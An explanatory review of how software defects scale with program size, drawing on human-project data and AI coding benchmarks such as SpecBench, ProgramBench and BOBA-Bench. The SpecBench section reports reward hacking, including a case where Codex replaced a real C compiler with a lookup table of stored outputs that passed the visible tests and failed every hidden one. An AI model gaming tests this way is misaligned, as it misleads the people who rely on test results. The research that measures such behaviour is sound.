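One proposed cause of rising defect density is that connections between parts multiply faster than the parts do. QSM suggests that connectivity may be the real driver of defect density, with size only loosely related to it.

Larger projects also require more coordination between people. Jones's other rules of thumb are that a project has one developer for every 150 function points and takes F^0.4 months. A project of 1,000 function points would have about 7 developers and take 16 months, while one of 10,000 would have about 67 and take 40. The number of pairs of developers who might misunderstand each other rises from 21 to 2,211, roughly a hundredfold for ten times the software. Coverity's explanations for the larger number of defects in large projects are also mostly about people. They include developers leaving, inconsistencies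 between branches of the code, unclear responsibility and uneven reviews.

Requirements are a third possible cause. On a large system nobody may know all of them, and they keep changing. Jones estimates that requirements grow by about 2% a month after they are agreed, and lists late additions that escape full quality control as a separate source of defects. If a schedule is 2.5 times as long, such additions have 2.5 times as long to accumulate. This would especially raise the density of requirements and design mistakes, which a static analyser mostly can't detect, so Jones's rising density and Coverity's flat or falling one could both be right.

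Other factors make large systems look better than their size alone would suggest. They are often older and have more users, whose reports lead to repairs, and their owners can afford more testing. After Linux developers began using Coverity's service, the average time to fix a newly detected defect fell from 122 days to 6. Faster repairs probably helped keep defect density steady as the kernel grew, but they are little evidence of how many defects the developers were adding.

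The worst large systems may also be missing from the data because they were cancelled before release. Jones and Bonsignour estimate that about 31% of projects around 10,000 function points are cancelled, and Jones names poor quality as the most common reason for cancelling large systems. If small projects are cancelled less often, a comparison of released systems leaves out a larger share of the bad large systems than of the bad small ones, and the measured exponent is too low.

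None of these datasets can separate the causes from one another or from the factors that hide them. Across projects, size varies together with age, number of users, staffing and testing. Within a single project such as Linux, the code grew while the developers were also changing how they dealt with defects. Still, the data make it unlikely that, in finished, maintained systems, the number of mistakes a static analyser finds grows much faster than the code. They don't rule out faster growth in misunderstood requirements or in wrong results that only a detailed specification would reveal.

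Working methods may affect defects much more than size does. For a 1,000-function-point project, Jones's estimating tool predicts 1 delivered defect with an expert team, inspections and thorough testing, and 407 with the novice team in the worst case. In the worked table above, defects left per KLOC rise only about ninefold while size rises a hundredfold. Both results come from models, but they illustrate how differences in method could easily hide an effect of size when researchers compare unrelated projects.

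### How hard people look

Defect counts also depend on how hard people search. Coverity's 2008 figures came from an older version of its tool with 12 kinds of check, which flagged about 0.3 defects per KLOC at first scan. With most checks enabled, Coverity typically found about 1 per KLOC across 2 billion lines of code. More users also report more defects. Jones estimates that after three months, an ordinary business application will have received 6 defect reports if it has 10 users and 24 if it has 1,000.

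AI agents have made searching for defects far more productive, even in code that experts have tested for years. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes looking for defects in LLVM, a set of compiler components used by the C compiler clang and the Rust compiler. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a miscompile is a translation that behaves differently from the original program. Lebar, an engineer with a decade of compiler experience, began in January 2026 with a fuzzer that generated random programs and checked whether compiling them changed their behaviour. It found five bugs in one part of LLVM over a few weeks, after which new bugs took longer to find.

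In May, Lebar had AI models build and run new fuzzers. One tested the part of LLVM that produces code for AMD's graphics processors, and it too slowed down until new bugs took hours to appear. Lebar then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read the source code of that part, using 50 agents at a time. They reported a bug every four minutes. In the part for ordinary x86 processors, they reported almost two a minute. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs in one afternoon, at a cost of more than $10,000, and weren't slowing down when Lebar stopped them.

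Some of these bugs were not real, because the agents relied on judgement, whereas every bug from the fuzzer was a demonstrable miscompile. The agents' bugs were also less severe on average. Lebar had examined only about 30 of them, roughly 20% of the x86 reports. In one very serious bug, LLVM could split an indivisible write to memory into two, which might corrupt data on rare occasions and would be extremely hard to trace. Lebar thinks a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding it.

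When the fuzzer slowed down, it had mostly run out of bugs it could find easily, but many others remained. The agents' steady pace gives a rough lower bound on the number of bugs within their reach. If each of these bugs is equally likely to be found next, the pace should fall by 20% once the agents have found a fifth of them. If Lebar would have noticed such a slowdown, the hundreds of bugs the agents reported were less than a fifth of the total, so the total would be above a thousand. The true number of defects could be smaller, because this total includes false reports.

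The higher rate in the x86 part doesn't mean that it has eight times as many defects as the AMD part, since the two may differ in size and in how easily an agent can spot a mistake. Lebar doubts that the AMD part is particularly buggy. Comparisons between LLVM and Claude's C compiler, a program of about 100,000 lines that AI agents wrote, need the same caution unless people search both equally hard. Results also depend on when the search is done. Days after the experiment, Anthropic released a new model and a new working mode for its coding agent, and Lebar's first trials suggested that together they cut the cost of finding a medium- or high-severity bug to about a fifth, though with very large error bars.

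## SpecBench and ProgramBench: whole programs judged by tests the agent never sees

Studies of human-written software depend on the defects people happened to find, and people search some programs much harder than others. Benchmarks offer more control because the organisers write tests, hide them from the agent and run them on the finished program. Each failed test points to a defect that the agent's own checks missed. SpecBench, published in May 2026, is the most direct measurement of how such failures change with program size.

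### Testing features alone and together

Each SpecBench task gives the agent a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests it can run while it works. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine the same features, as a user of the finished program would. Zhao and colleagues designed the held-out tests to require nothing beyond the specification, and for every task they have a reference program that passes both sets.

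One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The command SELECT picks columns from a table, JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY sorts rows into groups, and HAVING filters the groups. The visible tests check these commands separately. A held-out test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by a column from the join, and then filter the groups.

Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each command. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its GROUP BY code couldn't find the columns that JOIN had produced, because the pieces had no shared record of which tables and columns a query was using.

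Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate and call the difference the reward hacking gap. For this database, the gap is 65 percentage points. In machine learning, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture.

The gap can be much smaller than the share of held-out tests that fail. In one run, an agent wrote a C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, so the gap was 10 points even though 57% of the held-out tests failed. A program that does nothing has a gap of zero. The gap is close to the held-out failure rate only when nearly all the visible tests pass, which was usually the case.

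### The gap and program size

The experiments consisted of about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent tested with several models. Strong and weak models alike scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests were much lower and varied widely.

The gap was larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues report that it grew by 28 percentage points per tenfold increase in code in their abstract, and by about 27 in the main text, where they explain that the figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that nine out of ten runs stay below. The figure therefore describes bad runs, and although the average gap also grew, they don't give a rate for it. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000, where at least one agent passed every visible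 test and failed every held-out one.

Size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues note that some small programs involve difficult interactions, while some large ones divide easily into separate parts. The effective sample is also much smaller than the 2,000 runs, because they are all attempts at the same thirty or so programs. Only four of these have a reference version of 50,000 lines or more: a C compiler, a linker (which joins compiled files into one program), a JavaScript engine and the operating system kernel. A few unusually hard or easy programs among the largest could change the slope considerably.

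Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest still had one. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, so the absolute failure rates are probably out of date.

A better model doesn't necessarily have a lower scaling exponent, though. If it halves the failure rate at every size, the constant a in D = aL^b is halved and b stays the same. If it cuts the failure rate by the same number of percentage points at every size, from 10% to 5% in a small program and from 38% to 33% in a large one, failures grow proportionally faster with size and b rises, even though there are fewer failures at every size.

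More computation didn't reliably narrow the gap. Each agent worked inside a search procedure that repeatedly asked it to improve its program. The gap remained as the number of steps increased, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew. In an earlier experiment on code for graphics processors, the same team compared how often agents achieved a speed-up in an isolated test with how often the speed-up carried over to a full workload. The difference between the two rates widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Larger programs generally need more steps, so this could be one way size makes the gap worse.

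In the C compiler task, the search procedure chose a lookup table over a real compiler because it kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. Codex first wrote a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new version looked up each program it received in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

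Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. Far more often, agents missed unusual cases or built features that worked separately but not together, as in the SQL database. The term "reward hacking" covers all of these, but an unfinished design leaves real defects in a program the agent reported as working, while a lookup table is little evidence of how many mistakes an agent makes when it tries to write a compiler.

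### From the gap to a scaling exponent

Turning these results into a scaling exponent requires some assumptions. Suppose that the number of behaviours a program must get right grows in proportion to its lines of code, and that the held-out tests are a fair sample of those behaviours. Suppose also that 10% of them fail in a 5,000-line program, and that this share rises by 28 percentage points, to 38%, in a 50,000-line one. The larger program would then have ten times as many behaviours and 3.8 times the failure rate, so 38 times as many failing behaviours. The exponent is log₁₀ 38, or about 1.6.

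This is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Failing share, smaller program | Failing share at ten times the size | Growth in failing behaviours | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 66-fold | 1.82 |
| 10% | 38% | 38-fold | 1.58 |
| 20% | 48% | 24-fold | 1.38 |
| 40% | 68% | 17-fold | 1.23 |

The same slope in percentage points is compatible with values of the exponent b from 1.2 to 1.8, so b can't be determined from SpecBench without the exact failing share at each size.

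Like the share of defects that checks miss, the failing share can't exceed 100%. If it were 10% at 1,500 lines and rose by 28 points with every tenfold increase in code size, it would reach that limit at about 2.5 million lines.

The assumption about the number of behaviours contributes more to the exponent than the test results do. The held-out test suites are not larger for larger programs:

| Reference program | Average lines | Average held-out tests | Lines per held-out test |
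|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 102 | 50 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 80 | 170 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 99 | 460 |

If each program is run against about 90 tests, a 10% failure rate is 9 failed tests and a 38% rate is 34. Observed failures therefore rose 3.8-fold for ten times the code, an exponent of 0.58. The other 1.0 in the total exponent of 1.58 comes entirely from assuming that a program with ten times the code has ten times as many behaviours to get right. If behaviours grew more slowly than lines of code, say as L^0.8, the total would be 1.38.

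The assumption is reasonable but hard to check with so few tests. The JSON parser has 178 held-out tests for 1,500 lines, or one for every 8 lines, while the kernel has 38 for 110,000 lines, or one for every 2,900. The SQL database has only 11, so each test changes its score by 9 points.

### Other explanations for the larger gap

Even if the share of failing tests rises with program size, defects per line may not. A held-out test passes only if every feature it uses works. Suppose 2% of features are defective in programs of every size. A test that combines three features then fails 6% of the time, and one that combines twelve fails 22% of the time. If tests of larger programs exercise more code at once, their failure rate will rise even though the density of defects is constant. A test that starts an operating system and runs something on it presumably does exercise more code. Users would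 still run into more failures in larger programs, since real use also combines many features.

A single defect can also cause many test failures. The SQL database that failed 65% of its held-out tests had one basic flaw, the lack of a shared record of tables and columns. The exponent depends heavily on whether this counts as one defect or dozens. If mistakes in the basic design affect more behaviours in a larger program, the number of failed tests can grow faster than linearly with program size even when the number of defects does not.

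Limited time is another possible cause. Each step had a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a whole search usually took two to four hours. The reference kernel is more than 70 times as long as the JSON parser, so an agent had far less time per line for it. Some failures in large programs are probably due to parts the agent never wrote. Agents tend to build what the visible tests check, and the kernel has only 36 such tests, so they wouldn't have shown the agent that it had more to write.

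Programming language also varies with task size. Seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines are in Python, while nearly all of those at 25,000 lines and above are in C and none are in Python. In C, programmers manage memory by hand, and a small mistake can crash the program. Compilers, databases and kernels may also be harder per line than parsers. Giving the agent increasingly large parts of one specification would avoid this problem.

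One experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They expanded the visible set with tests that combine features and left the held-out set unchanged. For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, a drop of about three tests out of 11. The agent could evidently make the features work together once a visible test showed that they didn't. But for the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other programs it barely changed.

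The problem in the SQL case was mainly that the checks missed defects the agent could have repaired, while in the compiler case the agent couldn't build what the tests required. Both problems produce hidden defects, but better tests would reduce only the first. Nobody has measured how the share of each changes with program size.

SpecBench gives fairly good evidence that passing a test suite of constant size means less for a large program than for a small one. Its evidence that agents make more mistakes per line in large programs is weaker, because test design, working time and programming language could all produce the same pattern.

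### ProgramBench: rebuilding existing software

ProgramBench covers a much wider range of sizes, from a 212-line tool to a system of 2.7 million lines. Its 200 open-source programs have a median length of 8,635 lines. The agent receives each program's documentation and a compiled copy that it can run but not read. It must then write a new program that behaves identically, using any programming language but no internet access.

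Another agent, which could read the original source code, generated the tests. It ran the original program with many different inputs and recorded the results as tests, measuring which lines of code they reached as it went. There are 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per program. The agent rebuilding the program never sees them, but it can run the original to find out what the program should do in any situation. It has to decide which inputs to try.

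When *ProgramBench* launched, none of the nine models it tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. All the models did better on small command-line tools, such as the file manager nnn and the search tool fzf, than on large systems such as the PHP interpreter and the video software FFmpeg. The ranking of programs by difficulty was broadly similar across models, so it reflects the programs more than the quirks of particular models.

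The paper doesn't report how failures grow with lines of code, but the better results were concentrated among smaller programs. In 207 of the 1,800 runs, the new program passed at least 75% of the tests. The original programs in those runs had a median length of 3,068 lines, about a third of the median for the whole benchmark.

The agents had up to six hours and 1,000 steps, but in 98.1% of runs they handed in their work before reaching either limit, so lack of time wasn't the main reason for failure, though it may have been in SpecBench. GPT-5.4 typically issued only 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one go. In 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Many of these programs probably failed because the agent stopped too early, which leaves more behaviour undiscovered when the program is large.

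The rebuilt programs were also much shorter than the originals. Among those that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and most of the code was in one to three files. Missing features and the choice of language may each explain part of the difference, since agents wrote 36% of all their programs in Python, which is usually more compact than C or Rust. The number of defects per line therefore depends on whether the lines counted are the agent's or the original's. SpecBench has the same problem, as Codex's real C compiler had 7,900 lines and the reference version about 50,000.

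ProgramBench's own tests are less thorough for some of the largest programs. In a sample of 100 tasks, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines. For twelve programs, the researchers also compared their tests with the developers' own tests of the program's overall behaviour:

| Program | Lines run by ProgramBench's tests | Lines run by the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| jq (data processing) | 82.2% | 81.7% |
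| typst (typesetting) | 65.7% | 85.1% |
| PHP interpreter | 61.6% | 64.6% |
| FFmpeg (video and audio) | 46.7% | 59.0% |
| doxygen (documentation) | 13.0% | 24.8% |

FFmpeg has about 486,000 lines without its external libraries, and the tests never run about 260,000 of them. An agent could leave out everything those lines do without losing a point. If test coverage generally falls with size, the benchmark underestimates how much worse agents do on large programs. However, coverage was also low for a few small programs, and it was close to average for SQLite, which has about 75,000 lines.

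*ProgramBench Vetted*, an audit by the company Vetto, reports other problems in the released benchmark, including duplicated tests and faulty test environments. Duplicates affect the looser score. If 40 of a program's 770 tests check the same behaviour, one defect can cause more than 5% of the tests to fail and put the program below the 95% threshold. Vetto has a commercial interest in its own set of 50 similar tasks, but its concern about duplicates applies to any benchmark that uses the share of failed tests to measure defects.

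Scores improved quickly after publication. On 11 May 2026, five days after the date on the paper, the *ProgramBench* leaderboard showed GPT-5.5 passing every test on one of the 200 programs (0.5%) and at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of the programs. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, noted that the model had solved this first task at two reasoning-effort settings, once in C and once in Python. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a similar benchmark, and in June O'Connell (2026) reported in *MirrorCode* that AI can rebuild entire programs without seeing their source code.

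### High pass rates and flawless programs

On newer benchmarks of whole programs, agents pass nearly all the tests but often fail to deliver a program that passes every one. This can happen even if defect density is constant, because many small chances of failure add up.

In *GAMEASG-BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), nine combinations of model and coding agent wrote 47 browser games. Some checks examine the source code, for example to confirm that it declares the required functions. Others test the running game, partly through real mouse and keyboard input. The agent is given the game's rules and the interface the checks use. A game counts as a success if it passes all the source checks and all the essential behaviour checks.

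The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with Codex, passed an average of 93.2% of the behaviour checks, but only 26 of its 47 games (55.3%) met the strict standard. An average game has about 7 source checks and 13 or 14 essential behaviour checks. If checks failed independently, at the rates Zhang and colleagues report for each kind and the same in every game, about 36% of the games would pass all of them. The actual share was higher because failures cluster in the same games.

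Some of the strict failures may not be defects a player would notice. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's 47 games failed at least one source check, and these checks only match patterns in the code. But a single failed check can also mean that a game is unplayable. In GPT-6 Astra's version of a restaurant game, dragging with the mouse or a finger didn't serve the customers, although almost everything else worked.

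A driving game by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the same sort of defect as SpecBench's SQL database. Loading a prepared scenario stopped the game's clock, so the car no longer responded to the controls. The agent had tested scenarios while advancing the clock by hand, and had tested driving in a freshly loaded game, but had never tested driving after loading a scenario. Zhang and colleagues don't compare games of different sizes, so their results can't show whether such defects become more common as programs grow.

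Web applications show a similar pattern. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 products that agents built through 241 feature requests on Replit, a platform where people create software by talking to an agent. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their finished products passed every plan. Products have 32 plans on average, and if each plan independently had a 98% chance of passing, all 32 would pass 52% of the time. Among the products that Replit has made public, the share that passed every plan rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family.

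The best agents now also write complete software libraries and tools that pass large hidden test suites. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a specification, an empty folder and two hours for each of 17 projects based on existing open-source software. GPT-6 Astra with Codex passed every hidden test on 15 of them. On the other two, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Memory may have helped, because 11 of the projects are well known and the models have very likely seen their code in training.

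Across all 18 combinations of model and agent, 172 of 306 runs failed. In 51 of those, the tests never produced a complete result, usually because the agent ran out of time or didn't submit anything. Of the other 121 failures, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, including 23 that passed at least 99%. Under a strict score, a run that misses the deadline and a run that misses a single rule both count as failures, so the score can't be converted into a number of defects.

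As agents improve, it also becomes harder to measure whether hidden defects grow with program size. With 90 held-out tests per program, a 1% failure rate means about one failed test and a 2% rate means about two, a difference that chance can easily produce. With 2,000 tests, the same rates would mean about 20 and 40 failures. So near-perfect scores on test suites of ordinary size don't rule out a failure rate that doubles, or even triples, from small programs to large ones.

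### Small changes to very large systems

When an agent adds to an existing system, the amount of new code and the size of the system can both matter. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 changes to large open-source systems. The changes average about 5,500 lines and the systems 2.4 million. The agent receives the original proposal for each change, which describes its purpose and general design, and has to work out which parts of the system to alter.

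Claude Opus 5 had the best result, with 14 of 100 changes fully correct. With Claude Code, it passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour and completed 26.3% of the parts of the proposals that called for code. With the same agent, it had met the strict standard on 24 of the 47 browser games (51%). A typical change in Lolbench is several times as long as the median ProgramBench program among those that passed most of their tests, but it is tiny compared with the system it belongs to.

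The main problem was that agents didn't find all the places that needed changing. Human developers altered 65 files per change on average. When Peng and colleagues gave three agents a list of the relevant files and a description of the functions to provide, the share of fully correct changes rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, to at most 34%. A larger system has more places to overlook, which could plausibly cause more mistakes per line of new code. Studies of modules within a single program couldn't detect this effect.

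Agents also broke things that had worked before. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, broke 27% of the tests that should have kept passing. The rate was fairly similar for stronger and weaker models. It is a poor measure of the number of defects, because one mistake that stops a system from compiling can make thousands of tests fail.

These results don't isolate the effect of system size. The proposals leave out most of the detail a specification would contain, and on average they mention only 7.3% of the classes the developers had to create or change. An agent might do just as badly with such a proposal in a system of 50,000 lines, the smallest size Peng and colleagues accepted. Even with the extra help, at least two thirds of the changes were wrong or incomplete, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

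## BOBA-Bench: twenty requests in a row on the same code

In Lolbench, agents started from working code that people had written. An agent that builds a large program by itself soon depends mostly on its own earlier work, including mistakes that nobody has noticed. If those mistakes lead to further ones, hidden defects could grow faster than the program even if the agent stays equally careful throughout.

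Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built BOBA-Bench to measure this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from 140 open-source Python projects. On average, the agents completed about 95% of requests that started from correct code, but only 51% of the chains.

### How a chain works

Each request comes from a project's real history. Cuadron and Gupta looked for stretches where the developers had changed both the program and its tests, and kept those where the new tests failed before the change and passed after it. A language model then wrote a specification from the new tests, without access to the developers' solution. Models from three companies all had to rate the specification as specific enough, and the developers' own code had to pass every test at every step of the chain. For a typical request, the developers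 had changed 73 lines in three files.

The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, along with the code as it stood after the previous request. It can write and run its own tests, and it submits when it thinks it has finished. The grader then runs the held-out tests for this request and all earlier ones, skipping tests of any behaviour that the developers later replaced. A failure on the new request's tests counts as a silent miss, and a failure on a test that passed before counts as a regression.

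The agent never learns the result, or even that it is working on a chain. The next request starts from the same code whether or not it is correct.

### Single requests and whole chains

A chain is complete if the program passes every test after request 20. A stricter score also requires that the agent never missed a request or caused a regression. Across the ten models, 51% of chains were complete, but only 39% met the stricter standard. The difference consists of chains where the agent made a mistake and later fixed it.

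| Model | Requests complete within chains | Chains complete at the end | Chains with no miss or regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

The agents completed 66% to 84% of requests within chains, compared with 95% of requests that started from correct code. This gap overstates the increase in mistakes, because a request in a chain counts as complete only if the agent also repairs any earlier request whose tests are still failing. The agent caused a new failure, either a miss or a regression, in only 8.6% of requests in chains. In about 18%, it broke nothing new but left an old failure in place.

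The 95% may also be slightly too high. Cuadron and Gupta could measure it only at points in a project where the agent had completed every earlier request correctly, after retries if necessary, and those points probably come more often from easier projects.

As with other all-or-nothing scores, a constant failure rate can explain why so few chains are flawless. An agent with a 5% chance of failing any given request completes 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95^20). Cuadron and Gupta estimated such a rate for each model, and it predicted the share of flawless chains on the first attempt to within 3 percentage points.

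A single average can hide a rising rate, though. Among chains with no failure so far, the chance of a first failure rose from an average of 3.7% per request over the first five requests to 5.3% over the last five. Hard chains tend to fail early, so those that reach request 16 without a failure are easier than average, and the rate within a given chain may have risen more than these figures suggest. The chains differed a lot in difficulty. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 chains and none completed another 44. If the chains were equally hard, the expected number in each group would be less than one.

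The median chain started with 1,232 lines of code, and the developers' changes added a net 987 over the 20 requests. The rise in first failures could therefore be a small effect of program size, but later requests may also be harder for other reasons.

### Whether the code works matters more than who wrote it

Other researchers had already found that agents do worse when they build on their own code. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) used 100 shorter chains of about three bugs each. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair from the developers' correct code, but only 36.5% when they started from the code their own earlier repairs had left. The rate fell for all seven models and all three ways of managing the agent's memory tested. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference (36.9%).

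This experiment does not separate two possible causes. Agents might write code that is hard to extend even when it works, or they might write good code that contains a few mistakes. Better testing could help with the mistakes, but code that is hard to extend would make agent-built programs fragile however well people tested them.

Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one by the agent itself. Both versions had passed every held-out test so far. Across eleven models, the success rate on agent-written code ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower than on developer-written code to 0.8 points higher, and averaged 1 point lower. The difference was statistically clear for only three models.

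The disadvantage didn't clearly grow with the amount of agent-written code either. After 14 requests, the gap for the first five models tested ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.8 points better, but each figure is uncertain by at least 3 points in either direction.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a larger difference with older models. They removed the contents of some functions from existing projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then had to make a further change to either this code or the original. It did worse on the agent-written version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors were the clearest signs of trouble, while standard complexity measures explained little.

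These studies may not conflict. The models in Patel and colleagues' study, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are about a year older than the best ones in BOBA-Bench, and the largest drop was on multi-file changes to professional software. The differences in error handling also closely resemble hidden defects that the tests had missed. In both studies, "verified" means that the code passes a particular set of tests, and agents may leave more untested mistakes in large, complicated projects than in small ones.

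### After one unnoticed mistake

Mistakes had a much larger effect than authorship. For five models, Cuadron and Gupta took programs in which the agent had just missed a request and gave it the next one as if nothing were wrong. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so earlier failures weren't counted again. On average, the next request failed about 27% of the time, compared with 9% after correct work.

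Part of this difference comes from the difficulty of the requests rather than from the mistake. An agent is more likely to miss a request in a difficult part of a project, and the next request there is likely to be difficult too. As a control, three of the models attempted the same next requests starting from the developers' own code.

| Model | Next request fails after correct work | Next request fails after a miss | Same requests fail on the developers' code |
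|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, harder requests account for around half or less of the original gap. The remaining difference ranges from 9 points for Fable 5 to 19 for Kimi K3. The evidence for this difference is good for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 but only suggestive for Fable 5, whose interval includes zero. The agent kept its conversation after the miss in these tests, but starting a new conversation on the same broken code didn't help.

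With each additional open mistake, the odds that the next request would fail rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3, depending on the model. Odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding, so a 5% chance of failing is odds of 1 to 19. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 19, or a chance of about 9.5%.

The evidence for this doubling is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the first mistake. Programs with four or five open mistakes mostly occur late in difficult chains, and Cuadron and Gupta did not compare them with correct code. For this reason, they call the pattern descriptive.

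It is also unclear how many of the later failures come from new defects. In one of Jin and colleagues' chains, from the medical imaging project MONAI, an agent changed only two of the five files that a repair required. Its later change to another file was correct, but a test still failed because the earlier repair was incomplete. BOBA-Bench would count a similar case as two misses, even though there was only one defect.

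### How mistakes happen and why they stay

Of the first failures in a chain, 44% were regressions. Most of these broke something the agent itself had added, typically about three requests earlier.

In request 8 of one chain, GPT-5.6 had to add three decorators to cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. These decorators are short labels that a programmer puts above a function to turn it into a command. Two of them also had to work when used alone. Request 9 was for a way to combine all three on one function. The agent, now in a new conversation, searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators were new, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It rewrote them so that they worked together but no longer alone. The new test and 41 existing tests passed, but two held-out tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain.

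A person who joined a project halfway through could easily make the same mistake. The agent had no test that recorded the earlier requirement, and request 9 didn't mention it. As a program grows, more such requirements have to be preserved, and an agent that sees only the current request and the code has to infer them.

The agents' own tests did little to catch mistakes. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed almost as often (8.3%) as submissions in general (8.6%). More than half of the silent misses came after a passing run.

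Of the 12,401 held-out tests that started failing at some point, only 27% passed again later, and most of those did so within one or two requests. An agent is most likely to fix a mistake soon after making it, while still working on the same code, and after that the mistake tends to stay.

### A simple model of compounding

These results suggest a simple model of how misses could grow faster than the number of requests. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of missing each request and nobody repairs the misses. If that chance never changes, the average number of misses grows linearly, to 1 after 20 requests and 2 after 40.

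Now suppose that each open miss doubles the odds of missing the next request. With m open misses, the odds are 2^m to 19, and the chance of another miss is

p(m) = 2^m / (19 + 2^m)

This is 5% with no open misses, 9.5% with one, 17% with two, 30% with three and 46% with four. The table gives the average number of open misses over many chains. In the last column, the agent immediately repairs 40% of its misses, about the same share as the agents in BOBA-Bench repaired when told that their work had failed.

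| Requests | Constant 5% chance | Odds double with each open miss | Odds double, 40% repaired at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |

Without repairs, doubling the project from 10 to 20 requests roughly triples the open misses, a scaling exponent of about 1.7. Doubling it again to 40 multiplies them by five, an exponent of about 2.3. A team that watched the first ten requests would hardly notice the problem, because the average is only 0.15 above the constant-rate figure.

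The chains also vary widely around the averages. After 40 requests, 13% of them still have no misses, while half have seven or more. Two projects with the same agent and the same kind of work could therefore end up in very different states, depending on whether the agent made an early mistake.

Repairing 40% of the misses reduces the number left after 40 requests by more than two thirds, but it mostly delays the acceleration. That number still grows faster than linearly, with an exponent of about 1.3 from 10 to 20 requests and 1.9 from 20 to 40.

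The acceleration can't last, because the chance of missing a request can't exceed 100%. The chance is already 63% with five open misses, and by the time it levels off, the project has presumably failed.

The actual average falls between the first two columns. Across 2,800 first attempts, the agents caused 4,787 new failures (misses and regressions), or 1.7 per chain of 20. A constant 5% rate predicts 1 and the doubling model predicts 2.1. This only weakly supports compounding, because a minority of very difficult chains with many failures each would also raise the average.

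Much depends on the assumption that every open mistake can affect every new request. This is reasonable for BOBA-Bench, where most of the code is close together. For 98% of requests, the developers changed a file they had already changed for an earlier request in the chain, and for 72%, they changed a file they had also changed ten requests earlier.

A large program can have parts that hardly interact. Suppose the 40 requests are spread evenly over four independent parts, so that a miss in one part doesn't affect the others. Each part gets ten requests and ends up with 0.65 misses on average, which makes 2.6 in total instead of 10.4. As with human-written modules, adding more parts of the same kind makes the total grow linearly. The compounding in BOBA-Bench therefore suggests that misses grow faster than linearly within closely connected software, but not necessarily across a whole system.

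### What one message repairs

Cuadron and Gupta also tested the effect of a small amount of outside help. If held-out tests were failing after any of the first 19 requests, they sent the agent the same specification again with a message that its work had failed verification, but no details of what was wrong. The agent then had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

This raised the average share of complete chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. The repairs also raised the share of chains with at least one regression by 3 to 9 points, probably because the agent had to work out in a new conversation what it had written in the previous one.

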